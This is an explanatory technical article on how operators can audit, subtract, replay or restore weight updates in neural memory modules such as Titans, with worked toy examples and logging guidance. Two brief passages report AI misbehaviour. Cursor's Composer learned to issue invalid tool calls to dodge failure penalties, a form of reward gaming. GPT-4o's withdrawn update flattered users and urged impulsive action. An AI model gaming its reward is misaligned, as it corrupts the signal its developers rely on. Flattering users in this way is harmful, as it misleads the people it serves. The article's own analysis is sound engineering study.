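# Auditing and rolling back updates to a neural memory module in a deployed AI system

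## What a neural memory module is and how it changes in use

A neural memory module is a part of an AI model that stores information by changing its own weights while the model is in use. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Developers normally set them during training and then freeze them. After that, text affects a language model's answers only while it remains in the context window, the text the model can process at one time. When a model with a neural memory module reads a passage, the module's weights also change slightly, and the change can remain after the passage has left the context window. Auditing such a memory means establishing what changed, when, and because of which input, and rolling it back means reversing the change.

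Suppose a company runs an assistant with a module of this kind, and the assistant reads a supplier's brochure that wrongly lists a pump's warranty as five years instead of two. Weeks later, the brochure is no longer in the context window, but the assistant still tells customers five years. The operator wants to find out where the figure came from and remove it, preferably without losing everything else the assistant has learned since.

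### Explicit memory and memory held in weights

This is fairly routine with explicit memory, meaning stored text or database records. The operator searches the records for "warranty", reads the entry, checks its date and source, and deletes it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a framework paper, classifies such stores as "external addressable memory", made up of separate entries that a system can retrieve, revise and version one at a time. However, a summarizing step may overwrite the original record, and an old entry can rank so low in searches that the system never finds it again. The five-year figure might therefore survive in a summary, but a person could still read it there because the summary is text.

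A memory held in weights has no entry to search for, because each fact influences many weights and each weight helps store many facts. The same framework paper concludes that expiry, source tracking and deletion of single records become "substantially harder" once experience spreads across weights. The survey *Learning to Remember* (2026) likewise calls learned memory modules and weight edits "difficult to audit and delete", and recommends pairing them with outside records of where each change came from, logs of the edits, and tests for unintended side effects. Both works base these judgements on reading the literature and did not measure the difficulty.

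Developers accept the difficulty because a model reading from weights needs no search step and can draw on many scattered details at once. In *MoNe*, Cho, Chae and colleagues (2026) tested this at Qualcomm by attaching a neural memory to a small language model with half a billion weights. One task was to find the most frequent words in a text of 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The version with neural memory recovered 96% of the target words. A version that searched the text for relevant chunks and read only those recovered 60%, which is unsurprising because no single chunk contains the answer.

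### The Titans update, step by step

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) developed the best-known design, Titans, at Google Research. Its memory, M, is a small neural network inside a larger language model that takes a key and returns the matching value. Each token arrives as a list of numbers, xₜ, where t is the token's position in the sequence. Two matrices, fixed during earlier training, convert this list into a key kₜ and a value vₜ. As an illustration, the key might stand for "warranty on this pump" and the value for "five years", although real keys and values carry no such labels.

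The model then checks how badly the memory, as it stood before this token, would have done at producing the value from the key:

ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ) = ‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

This number, the loss, is the squared distance between what the memory returned and what it should have returned. From it the model computes the gradient ∇ℓ, which gives, for every weight in the memory, how much the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Moving the weights the opposite way makes the error smaller. Two equations carry out the move:

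Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

Behrouz and colleagues use the gradient to measure surprise. When the memory already returns nearly the right value, the gradient is close to zero and almost nothing is written, while a large mismatch produces a large write. *Titans + MIRAS* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni, 2025), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of a memory that has been summarizing a financial report and then receives a picture of a banana peel. The factor θₜ sets how strongly the new surprise counts.

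The term ηₜSₜ₋₁ is momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the current one. The designers added it because gradients can shrink quickly after a surprising moment, and the memory would then fail to store the material that follows, which may matter just as much. For example, a brochure might give a startling figure first and its conditions in the next sentence.

The number αₜ, which lies between 0 and 1, controls forgetting. At each step, the update rule shrinks every existing weight in the memory by that fraction, so a value near 0 leaves old content almost unchanged and a value near 1 erases nearly all of it. A module of fixed size needs some way to forget, or it would fill up over a text of millions of tokens.

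A toy memory with a single weight, w, shows how surprise, momentum and forgetting interact. The memory returns w times the key, the key and the value are both 1, and w starts at 0 with no momentum. With θ = 0.1, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the first token gives a gradient of −2, so S and w both become 0.2. Even if the following tokens cause no surprise and the gradient is exactly zero, w rises to 0.28 and then to about 0.30, because momentum carries the first token's update forward. At the next step, forgetting outweighs momentum and w falls slightly.

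In the real system, components trained beforehand compute η, θ and α from the current token, so the values aren't constant. The brochure that supplies the false figure therefore also affects how strongly the memory writes it and how much older content fades in the same step.

To read from the memory, the model turns the current input into a query and passes it through the memory without changing any weights. An assistant in conversation both reads and writes, and in one of the three Titans variants each operation affects the other. In that variant, the model retrieves content relevant to the current segment of text, combines it with the segment using attention (the mechanism by which language models relate tokens to one another), and writes the result back to the memory. A customer's question about the pump could therefore bring up "five years", and the answer could be written into the memory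 as new material. Behrouz and colleagues did not study false statements, but their equations allow this to happen.

### Other designs

Titans belongs to an older family of *fast weights*, so named because they change quickly while the rest of the network stays fixed. The simplest members use a single matrix as the memory. Linear attention multiplies each key by its value and adds the product to the matrix, which eventually overfills it. The delta rule refines this by removing the value the matrix already holds for that key before writing the new one. Both fit the same scheme as Titans. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* that taking gradient steps on a key-to-value loss with a purely linear memory gives the delta rule, and that computing every gradient at the starting weights, instead of the current ones, gives linear attention.

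One method drops keys and values and continues the model's ordinary training, predicting the next token, on the text it is reading. In the main setup, the model takes one gradient step for every thousand or so tokens, which makes about 128 updates for the longest texts tested. Only the feed-forward layers (the parts of each block that process tokens one at a time) in the last quarter of the network change, so an auditor would at least know which weights to look at. Each of those blocks also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned before release.

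For MoNe, Cho and colleagues chose a loss that rewards agreement between the memory's output and the target value and, unlike the loss in Titans, doesn't depend on a prediction error. A passage that repeats what the memory already holds can therefore still cause a substantial write, so the size of a logged change is a poor guide to whether its content was new.

Another group stores experience in adapters, small sets of added weights that alter a model's behaviour and that an operator can detach. Most are low-rank adapters (LoRA), each the product of two thin matrices, so they contain far fewer numbers than the layers they modify. *RPMem* (2026) describes a system that keeps such a memory for each user and revises it after every session. With this memory, the language model took 0.055 seconds on average to process a query about a conversation history of about 32,000 tokens, compared with 4.287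 seconds when it reread the whole history.

Consolidation goes further and moves material from the context into the main body of the model. In Cortex, a system built at ByteDance (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the model reads a context and invents questions that the context might help answer. It answers them with the context in view, then trains a small set of new weights to give similar answers without it. Those weights go into the feed-forward layers, either as low-rank changes or as extra channels, and can later be merged into the ordinary weights. After 50 factual edits in a row on a model with 14 billion parameters, Cortex retained 88.9% of the improvement that the contexts had produced and 99.8% of the original performance on unrelated questions. The process is harder to audit because the training text is the model's own questions and answers rather than the original context, and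 the test protocol forbids storing past contexts.

Google's sleep framework, described in *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026), alternates waking periods, when the model takes in new data, with sleep, when it takes in little or none. The model's memory is a chain of blocks that update at different rates. During sleep, the model trains newly activated weights in a slower block to reproduce what a faster block holds, and deactivates some weights in the faster one. It then "dreams", which means it generates practice material and trains on it, with an emphasis on recently added knowledge. If the warranty figure went through this cycle, the operator could no longer expect to find it in the weights where it was first stored, and would also have to consider that the practice material might contain it.

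### Memories that end with the session and memories that last

How much of this is an operational problem depends on how long the changed weights are kept. In the method of Tandon and colleagues, every new text starts from the same initial weights, so the pump figure disappears once the system discards the session's weights. The operator then only has to correct whatever the assistant wrote or did before that. An operator may want an audit trail for such a memory, but has little need for a procedure to roll back weeks of learning.

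The same mechanism can be made persistent simply by saving the memory's final state to a file. Cho and colleagues note that MoNe's final state can serve many queries and can absorb new text later without rereading the old. RPMem is designed to persist and keeps one memory per user. Its developers measured its size and update speed over as many as 64 sessions. Separating users limits the damage, since the false figure reaches only one person's assistant. In some designs, as in *Delta N-gram* (2026), removal only requires emptying a user's separate patch. A memory that many users share is harder to deal with, because the brochure uploaded by one customer affects the answers that all the others get, and their legitimate contributions are stored in the same weights.

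Persistent designs are mostly meant to retain everything. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, consider this a main reason that memory in weights is hard to deploy. Their system at Samsung adds a small controller that determines what to write, how deeply, and for how long, and they test whether the model declines to answer from an expired fact. This would help with a warranty period that was once five years and has since changed. It would help less with a figure that was wrong from the start, because nothing obvious would lead the controller to give it an early expiry date.

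### What deployed products do

As of late 2026, most memory in commercial assistants is text. *Hypomnemata and the New Industrialization of Memory in GenAI* (Dobson, 2026) describes the feature that first appeared in ChatGPT as selected summaries of earlier conversations, which the application places next to the user's current prompt without changing the underlying model. OpenAI's 2025 announcement, quoted in *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026), is less specific. It promised that ChatGPT "now remembers more of your past chats", which could describe either text or neural memory.

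Google's Gemini can import a user's memories from a rival assistant, and Gaertner shows that the user pastes in a block of text titled "User Onboarding Memory Log". Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that Anthropic's Claude Code takes notes on users' preferences and feedback. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) also uses the term "dreaming", for a process that organizes an agent's memory and corrects mistakes in it. Anthropic lists this process under context engineering, which means choosing what a model reads, whereas Google's dreaming trains weights.

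Engram, a startup that sells models trained on a customer's own material, has a commercial interest in an alternative to text memory. It still agrees, in *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), that text memory is the main way today's agents accumulate knowledge.

The clearest documented exception is the coding tool Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction, turns them into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, tests for regressions, and releases the result to everyone. Cursor has said that releasing a new version of Tab, its code-completion model, and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

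Cursor's Composer shows what unwanted learning from use looks like in a live product, though it is not strictly a memory module because Cursor aims to improve a skill, not store facts. Cursor used to discard examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as negative examples. This fix is further training, so the earlier updates remain in the model's history and later ones must outweigh them.

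Engram is closer to a true memory in weights. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram trains pretrained models on information specific to each customer, and its work with the legal AI company Harvey combines knowledge in weights with notes and document search. The venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins describes a product that learns about an organization ahead of time and compresses that knowledge into a reusable memory. So most of the learning happens before the model answers questions, rather than token by token during a conversation as in Titans.

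Google presents Titans and the sleep framework as research. In its October 2026 post *The sleep framework*, Google Research describes language models as "largely static" once deployed. No large vendor appears to have disclosed a Titans-style module inside a commercial assistant, but vendors don't publish everything about their systems, so an undisclosed one could exist.

### The vocabulary of recording and reversing

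An *update* is one write to the memory, caused by a known input or batch of inputs. In the pump example, suppose the assistant's memory persists and has had 5,000 updates, and that the brochure caused update 4,000.

The *delta* of an update is the memory's weights after the update minus its weights before it. For Titans, the second equation gives Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁ = Sₜ − αₜMₜ₋₁. This difference reflects more than the brochure, because Sₜ includes momentum from earlier inputs and the last term fades everything already stored.

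A *snapshot* is a complete saved copy of the memory's state, including its momentum. Suppose the operator resets the toy memory's weight from 0.2 to the original 0 but leaves the momentum at 0.2. At the next step, even with no surprise, the weight rises to 0.1, partly restoring the false figure.

An *update log* records, in order, what the system wrote to the memory, from which source and under which settings. An update's *provenance* is the part of this record that links it to a source, a user and a process. In the pump case, the operator could use provenance to see that update 4,000 came from a supplier's brochure, who uploaded the brochure, and which program passed it to the memory.

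*Restoration* returns the whole memory to an earlier snapshot. Restoring the state just before update 4,000 removes the false figure, but also everything the assistant learned in the thousand updates after it. Restoring the documents alone would not be enough. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026), which describes a system with versioned external records, states that going back to an older set of records leaves neural updates in place. Getting the old behaviour back also requires the same model weights, tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and text-generation settings, as well as hardware and software that give repeatable results.

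*Selective removal* takes out the influence of chosen updates and keeps the others, which is what the operator in this case wants. The most direct method is *replay*, in which the operator loads the snapshot from before the brochure and then reruns updates 4,001 to 5,000 from the log. The standard for judging any method is the *reference memory*, the memory that would exist if the assistant had never made the unwanted update.

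Most of the remaining techniques come from two established research fields. *Machine unlearning* removes the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. *Model editing* changes a chosen fact or behaviour by directly altering a few weights. One common form adds a very simple matrix to a single layer. In the pump example, unlearning would target the brochure and everything the memory took from it, including errors nobody has noticed yet. An edit would replace "five years" with "two years" and leave the brochure's other claims in the memory. Researchers in both fields have worked mainly on models that had finished training, so their results don't automatically apply to a memory that keeps updating while the operator repairs it.

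## Why one update cannot simply be subtracted

Programmers routinely undo single changes with version control software such as Git, which records successive versions of a set of files. Git can list the lines that a change added or removed, and it can revert that change while keeping later ones. This works because every line has a specific location in a file, a person can read the difference between two versions, and most later changes affect other lines. If a later change edited the same lines, Git reports a conflict and a person decides how to resolve it.

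An explicit memory can have much the same protection. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control to the text memory of AI agents built with Google's Agent Development Kit. Each time an agent writes to its memory, ChronoMem logs the event, saves a snapshot of the whole memory, and attaches a readable description of which facts were added, updated or removed. To go back, it loads the chosen snapshot and cuts off every later version. Like Git's "reset" command, this restores an earlier state rather than removing a single change. ChronoMem has no branching or merging, but Su and colleagues point out that Google's Vertex AI service keeps a revision history for each memory, so an operator can return one entry to its earlier wording without changing the others.

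Tests of ChronoMem also show why the operator has to change the memory itself. The agent took in an entire conversation history, received a request to go back to an earlier point, and then had to answer questions as if the later material had never arrived. On long conversations, with a Llama model of 8 billion parameters, ChronoMem scored 36.1% on a measure of overlap with the correct answers. Telling the model to disregard the later material, without changing the memory, scored 2.3%. Loading an earlier version is routine once somebody has identified it, but ChronoMem was weak at finding the right version from a request in ordinary language. It succeeded on the first try in 20.5% of cases on one benchmark and 33.4% on another.

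Undoing a database transaction is harder when later transactions have used its result. Suppose a bank finds that a deposit recorded on Monday was fraudulent, and that on Tuesday the system calculated interest on the inflated balance. Deleting the deposit leaves the interest wrong. The bank could restore Sunday's backup and rerun the log up to just before the fraud, but it would lose every legitimate transaction since then. If the log records what each transaction read and wrote, the bank can instead list the ones that used the false balance, directly or through other transactions, and repair only those. In a neural memory, that list would include nearly every later update, because nearly all of them read and change the same weights.

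### A memory with two weights

A memory with only two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. Write the weights as m = (m₁, m₂) and start both at zero. A key k is also a pair of numbers, and the memory answers it with the dot product m·k, which multiplies the two pairs entry by entry and adds the results. To store a value v under a key, the memory follows the delta rule with a full-sized step:

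m ← m + (v − m·k)k

The term in brackets is the error, which is the difference between the value v to be stored and what the memory already returns for the key. If the key has length 1, as both keys below do, the memory returns exactly v for that key after the write.

The bad update comes first, with k = (1, 0) and v = 1. The memory returns 0, so the error is 1. The update's delta is therefore (1, 0), and the weights become (1, 0).

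The next update is a good one, with k = (0.6, 0.8) and v = 1. The two keys overlap, so the memory already returns 0.6 for the new key. The error is only 0.4, so the update adds 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.24, 0.32) and the weights become (1.24, 0.32).

If the operator now subtracts the logged delta (1, 0), the weights become (0.24, 0.32), and the memory returns 0.4 for the good key instead of 1. Replaying only the good update from zero gives (0.6, 0.8), which is the reference memory.

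| State of the memory | Weights | Answer to the bad key | Answer to the good key |
|---|---|---|---|
| After both updates | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| Bad delta subtracted | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Replay without the bad update | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The subtraction damages the good fact because the bad update supplied 0.6 of the good answer. The good update added only the missing 0.4, so its delta is correct only when combined with the weights that the operator has now removed. At the bad key, the reference memory returns 0.6 because the good key resembles the bad one. The subtraction returns 0.24 there, which is further from the reference but closer to zero, so an operator who checked that key alone might prefer the subtraction.

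Subtraction fails in this example because the two updates share weights. If the good key had been (0, 1), it would have used only the second weight, and subtraction would have worked. In a real memory, keys overlap to varying degrees, so most later updates depend at least slightly on the bad one, and small errors from a thousand updates can add up.

### When a formula removes an update exactly

Subtraction is exact in a purely additive memory such as basic linear attention, which adds v times k at each step regardless of what it already holds. The two updates above would then give (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8) in either order, and subtracting (1, 0) would leave (0.6, 0.8). But the same additive rule makes recall worse. While the memory holds both facts, it returns 1.6 for the good key, though the stored value was 1.

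The earliest work on machine unlearning relied on the same property of sums. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes how Cao and Yang made the learning algorithm depend only on a small number of sums computed from the training data. To forget an example, the developer subtracts its terms from the sums and recomputes the model. The approach suits simple models, such as linear regression, for which a few sums contain everything the algorithm needs.

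The delta rule also allows exact removal, though not of the delta in its original form. Rearranging the rule gives:

m ← (I − kkᵀ)m + vk

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and kkᵀ is the table of products of the key's entries with one another. The old weights enter this equation only through multiplication by a matrix that depends solely on the new key. If two memories differ before an update, the update multiplies their difference by that matrix.

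The operator can therefore carry the bad delta forward through the good update:

(I − kkᵀ)(1, 0) = (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

This is what remains of the bad update in the final weights, including its effect on how much the good update wrote. Subtracting it gives (1.24, 0.32) − (0.64, −0.48) = (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the result of replay. If there are more later updates, the operator multiplies by one such matrix for each, in the order they happened. This requires the logged delta and the later keys, but not a snapshot or the later values.

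Carrying the delta forward matters most when something has already overwritten the bad fact. Suppose the brochure stored a warranty of 5 years under the key (1, 0) in an empty memory, and a later, correct document stored 2 years under the same key. The memory now returns 2 years. Subtracting the brochure's original delta of (5, 0) would make it return -3 years. The carried delta is zero because the overwrite left nothing of the brochure's update to remove.

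Decay also changes how much the operator should subtract. If the Titans forgetting factor α were 0.001 for each of the thousand updates after the brochure, decay alone would leave about 37% of the brochure's delta. Subtracting the full original delta would then leave a negative imprint about 63% as large. The operator can correct for this if the log contains every value of α. The operator can also correct for momentum if the delta covers both momentum and weights, because a single-layer memory transforms the two together by a known matrix at each step.

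All of this assumes that the later keys and values, and settings such as α, would have been the same without the bad update. That assumption fails when an assistant writes its own answers back to memory. In the two-weight example, the second value of 1 could have come from the assistant itself. A customer asked about the pump, and the assistant read the answer 1 from its memory under the key (1, 0), then stored it under the new key (0.6, 0.8). The keys, values and final weights are identical to those in the first example. But without the brochure, the assistant would have read 0 and stored nothing, so the reference memory is now (0, 0). The formula still gives (0.6, 0.8), so the second key still returns the false value of 1.

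The same weights therefore need different corrections depending on where the second value came from, and the operator can't tell which applies unless the log recorded it. A later update can also depend on an earlier one without any conversation. The Titans variant that mixes retrieved memory into the text before writing produces keys and values for each segment that partly reflect what the memory held. If several layers of a language model contain a memory, the output of a lower memory also helps determine the keys that reach the higher ones. A false fact in the lowest memory can then change what the others store, even when the incoming documents are accurate.

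### Memories with several layers

Titans can use a memory with two or more layers, which Behrouz and colleagues found more effective than a single layer. For such a memory, no general formula gives how later updates alter a delta. Consider two layers of one weight each, a and b, which turn a key of 1 into the answer a × b. Suppose a later update stores the value 4 by taking a gradient step of size 0.1 on half the squared error. The change to a is then 0.1 × (4 − ab) × b, and the change to b is 0.1 × (4 − ab) × a, so each weight's change depends on the other weight.

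Suppose an earlier bad update added 1 to a and nothing to b, so its delta is (1, 0). If the memory would have been at (1, 1) without the bad update, the later update changes this difference to (0.9, 0.1). If it would have been at (1, 2), the later update changes the difference to (0.6, −0.2). The later update's effect on the bad delta depends on everything else in the memory, so the operator can't calculate it from the later keys alone. To get the exact answer, they have to replay the later updates on the corrected weights.

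*TNT* (Li, Behrouz and colleagues, 2025), which presents a faster way to train such memories, makes the same distinction between linear memories and deep ones with non-linear updates. It also describes a common way to save time, in which developers divide the text into chunks, often of 16 to 64 tokens, and compute every gradient in a chunk from the memory's state at the start of that chunk. The gradients within a chunk therefore don't depend on one another, and they add up. An operator who caught a bad token before the chunk ended could subtract its contribution exactly, after allowing for any decay and momentum. But the next chunk's gradients are computed from the weights that this one produced, and a brochure of a few pages would fill dozens of chunks.

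A result from ordinary model training suggests that subtracting one update leaves behind its effect on later updates. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) approximates a trained network's final weights as the starting weights plus two sums. The first adds up the gradients that each example would have produced at the starting weights. Order doesn't matter in this sum, and a developer can remove one example's share with little computation. The second contains the interactions, meaning how each step changed the gradients of the steps after it.

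In the two-weight memory, the order-free sum is (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), and the interaction between the updates is (−0.36, −0.48). These add up to the final weights, (1.24, 0.32). Subtracting (1, 0) removes the bad update from the order-free sum but leaves the whole interaction, which is the error in the table above. The same error can affect amnesiac unlearning, a method that logs training updates and later reverses those involving the unwanted data.

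For a network trained on one example at a time, Thudi and colleagues calculated that computing even the largest interaction terms involving a given example would take at least as much computation as the training itself. Their estimate of the leftover error grows with the number of steps, the distance the weights have moved, and the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly gradients change as weights change. In their tests on image classifiers, the estimate rose almost in proportion to the number of steps. They did not test memories written during use, but those memories are also updated by gradient steps, so subtraction will probably become less accurate the longer a bad update goes unnoticed.

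### The same facts in a different order

Swapping the order of the two updates in the small memory also changes the repair. If the good update comes first, it sets the weights to (0.6, 0.8), and the bad update then moves them to (1, 0.8). The reference memory is still (0.6, 0.8), but the correction is now (0.4, 0) instead of (0.64, −0.48). Subtracting the logged delta works here because no update followed the bad one.

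This matters for methods that use only the current weights and the unwanted data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies two linear models that learned the same datasets in opposite orders. Both then undergo gradient ascent, which changes the weights to increase the error on the unwanted data. The paper proves that the two models' predictions move apart exponentially as unlearning continues, so beyond some point at least one of them must differ from a model retrained without that data.

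They found a similar effect in language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in one of four orders, then used the same procedure to try to unlearn one of the datasets, a set of safety refusals. The resulting loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% between orders. Models were usually slowest to unlearn the material they had learned last. For example, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gradient ascent lowered the log-probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last.

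One reason, suggested by the two-weight memory, is that gradient ascent may not reverse a bad update. If the bad update came last, the memory returns 1 for the bad key, so the error and its gradient are zero and gradient ascent changes nothing. If the bad update came first, the memory returns 1.24, and gradient ascent raises it further above the correct 0.6.

Yu and colleagues experimented on fine-tuned models, and their argument doesn't cover methods that use the retained data or that prepare for removal during training. An operator with snapshots and an ordered log is in a better position to undo an update. Still, the result is a reason to doubt claims that a tool can clean a memory without a record of its history.

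### Why the updates cannot be run backwards

Without a snapshot or a logged delta, the operator usually cannot start from the current weights and undo the updates one at a time, latest first, because the memory's compression is lossy. The memory has a fixed size however long the text is, so many different histories must end in the same weights.

When the delta rule takes a full-sized step, each write erases everything the memory previously held along the new key. After the correct document has set the warranty to 2, the weights are the same whether the earlier figure was 5 or 50. No calculation can recover the earlier weights from the later ones, even with the document's key and value, because the matrix I − kkᵀ has no inverse. Smaller steps erase less and can be reversible in exact arithmetic, but reversing them magnifies rounding errors along with whatever has faded, and over thousands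 of updates those errors can swamp the result.

### How few systems offer rollback

Rollback is rare even in systems whose memory is easier to repair. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on AI agents and their stored state by the operations each covers. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 200 with writing it, but only 27 expose any rollback mechanism. None of the 435 works reported how often recovery from a corrupted memory succeeded or what resources it required.

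The figure of 27 combines three different abilities: reverting something in the agent's own memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. In the pump case, only the first would correct the memory, and it would not help customers who had already bought a pump on the promise of a five-year warranty. The count is also rough. When a second person independently classified 236 of the works, the two classifiers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as offering rollback. Even if the true number were several times higher, it would still be well below the 269 works on retrieval.

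Ding and colleagues found no work on memory held in weights that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and revert that update without replaying the entire training history. The closest systems they describe keep what the agent learns in separate adapters, so a bad update at least stays inside one adapter.

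## Keeping snapshots and logs, and replaying the good updates

Replay avoids the difficulties of subtraction because it runs each later update again on weights that never held the false figure. The operator does not have to work out how the bad update altered the later ones, however many layers the memory has. If the later inputs would have been the same without the brochure, the result is the reference memory. Researchers therefore judge methods that need less computation by how close their results come to those of replay or full retraining.

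The system has to save snapshots and logs from the start, though, because the operator can't later create a missing snapshot from before the brochure or a missing log of what came after.

### What to record at each write

An exact replay needs these records.

| Record | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|
| Inputs in order, with the boundaries between chunks and sessions | The same text in another order or grouping gives different weights |
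| Source, user and process | To identify the updates to leave out |
| Random seeds | To repeat any random choices |
| Learning rate, momentum and forgetting values (θ, η and α in Titans) | They determine how much each update writes and erases |
| Momentum or optimizer state, in every snapshot | Earlier updates continue to act through it |
| Versions of the model, tokenizer, software and hardware | Different versions can round numbers differently |
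| Which requests the system processed together | This can also change the rounding |
| Any answer from the memory that fed into the write | To find later updates that depended on the bad one |

Some designs require saving more than weights and momentum. In *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026), which studies memories that change as a model reads, the memory's state also includes "master accumulators", typically higher-precision copies of the weights in which small changes can add up. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends also recording which attention software the system used, the numerical precision and the state of any caches.

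A replay of Titans could recompute θ, η and α from the tokens, but logging them still helps the operator check the replay. Before an emergency, the operator can rerun part of the log with nothing left out and compare the result with the live memory. *M²AdaptVLA* (2026) describes such a check for a robot that stores its memory in fast weights. The system saves the memory's state before a write and the camera images used for that write, then repeats the write. The order and timestamps of the stored items should match exactly, and the weights should match up to numerical precision.

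### How much storage this takes

Suppose the memory has 100 million weights and the system stores each in two bytes. The weights take 200 MB, and momentum, with one value per weight, takes another 200 MB, so each snapshot is 400 MB. If the memory makes 10,000 updates a day, saving a snapshot after every update takes 4 TB a day, while hourly snapshots take 9.6 GB a day. Logging the inputs adds only 40 MB a day if each update comes from 1,000 tokens at four bytes per token.

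With hourly snapshots, the operator can still recover the state before any chosen update by loading the last snapshot before it and replaying the updates in between (at most about 400). Storing every delta instead wouldn't generally save much space, because the delta of a deep memory can contain as many numbers as the memory itself.

Engineers already weigh snapshots against logs for memories written during use, though only over a few tokens at a time. Several recent language models contain linear memories that follow a form of the delta rule. To speed up these models, engineers can have a small drafting component propose several tokens, which the full model checks together. The system then has to remove any rejected tokens from the memory. *SpecLA* (2026) compares saving a snapshot for each proposed token, which makes recovery quick but takes a lot of space, with saving only the tokens,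 which takes very little space but repeats computation.

*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) combines one snapshot with a short list of recent inputs to the memory, already converted into keys, values and decay factors. It removes rejected tokens by dropping them from the end of the list. On two models with about 120 billion parameters, this gave about 1.8 times the throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program that saves a snapshot for each proposed token. The outputs matched those of ordinary processing except for small rounding differences. But after about 16 accepted tokens, the system merges the list into the snapshot and clears the list, so an operator couldn't use it to remove last week's brochure. A log for auditing would have to keep those records for much longer.

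Compressing snapshots also saves space, but the memory should continue from a full-precision copy. Liou and colleagues tested a memory that repeatedly continued from a state rounded to four bits per value. After 128,000 tokens, the rounding had changed a 4-billion-parameter model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.136 (identical predictions would give zero). The divergence was 0.0038 when the system used the four-bit copy only for reading and carried a full-precision copy forward.

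The timing of snapshots matters as well as their number. If the system needs the state after token 350 and the nearest earlier snapshot is from token 300, it has to process 50 tokens again. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) ran a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone, where each snapshot of its recurrent memory took about 50 MB. Standard software saved snapshots at points that suited ordinary chat, and so reprocessed an average of 111 tokens per request that a better-placed snapshot would have covered. Tandem instead saves a snapshot where successive requests start to differ. The operator of a shared memory could similarly take an extra snapshot before the assistant reads anything from a new or untrusted source, since a rollback is more likely to start there.

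### Restoring an earlier version

Restoration is the simplest use of a snapshot and takes only minutes, but it costs the operator every good update since then.

OpenAI restored a whole model in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The decision was similar to rolling back a neural memory module, although GPT-4o is not one and OpenAI had trained the update before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model had become too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

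Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly. The system prompt is the set of instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

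The withdrawn update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic in combination, so OpenAI couldn't just remove one faulty part. Restoring the old version removed all the improvements along with the fault. OpenAI could build another update from its training materials, but an operator who restores a neural memory without a log has no reliable way to recover what users taught it after the snapshot.

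Restoring a snapshot is faster than replaying updates, and somebody may already have tested the restored version. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that the benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests for a released model all refer to one exact set of weights. They apply again once the operator restores those weights. Replay produces a new set of weights, which needs new tests. The operator could therefore restore a snapshot at once to stop the harm, run the replay on a separate copy, and switch to that copy after testing it. The log would have to keep recording in the meantime so that the replayed copy can also receive the updates made to the restored memory.

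### A bit-exact replay

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, tested whether a replay can match its target bit for bit. The experiments fine-tuned ordinary language models, not a memory written during use. They are still relevant to such a memory because the models learned through a sequence of gradient steps with momentum, as Titans does.

During fine-tuning, the system processes examples in small batches and writes a 32-byte record for each batch. Eight bytes hold a random seed, and another eight hold a tag that identifies the examples and their order. The learning rate and the training step number take four bytes each. The batch length takes two bytes, and so does a marker showing whether the batch completes a training step, since one step can combine several batches. The last four bytes are a checksum for detecting damage to the record.

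Besides these 32 bytes, the log includes a larger, separate file that lists the full identifiers of the examples in order. In the test with 2.8 billion parameters, the batch records took 0.65 MB and the list of identifiers 3.45 MB. Together they were about 0.04% of the size of one 11.1 GB snapshot. Another store holds the text of the examples.

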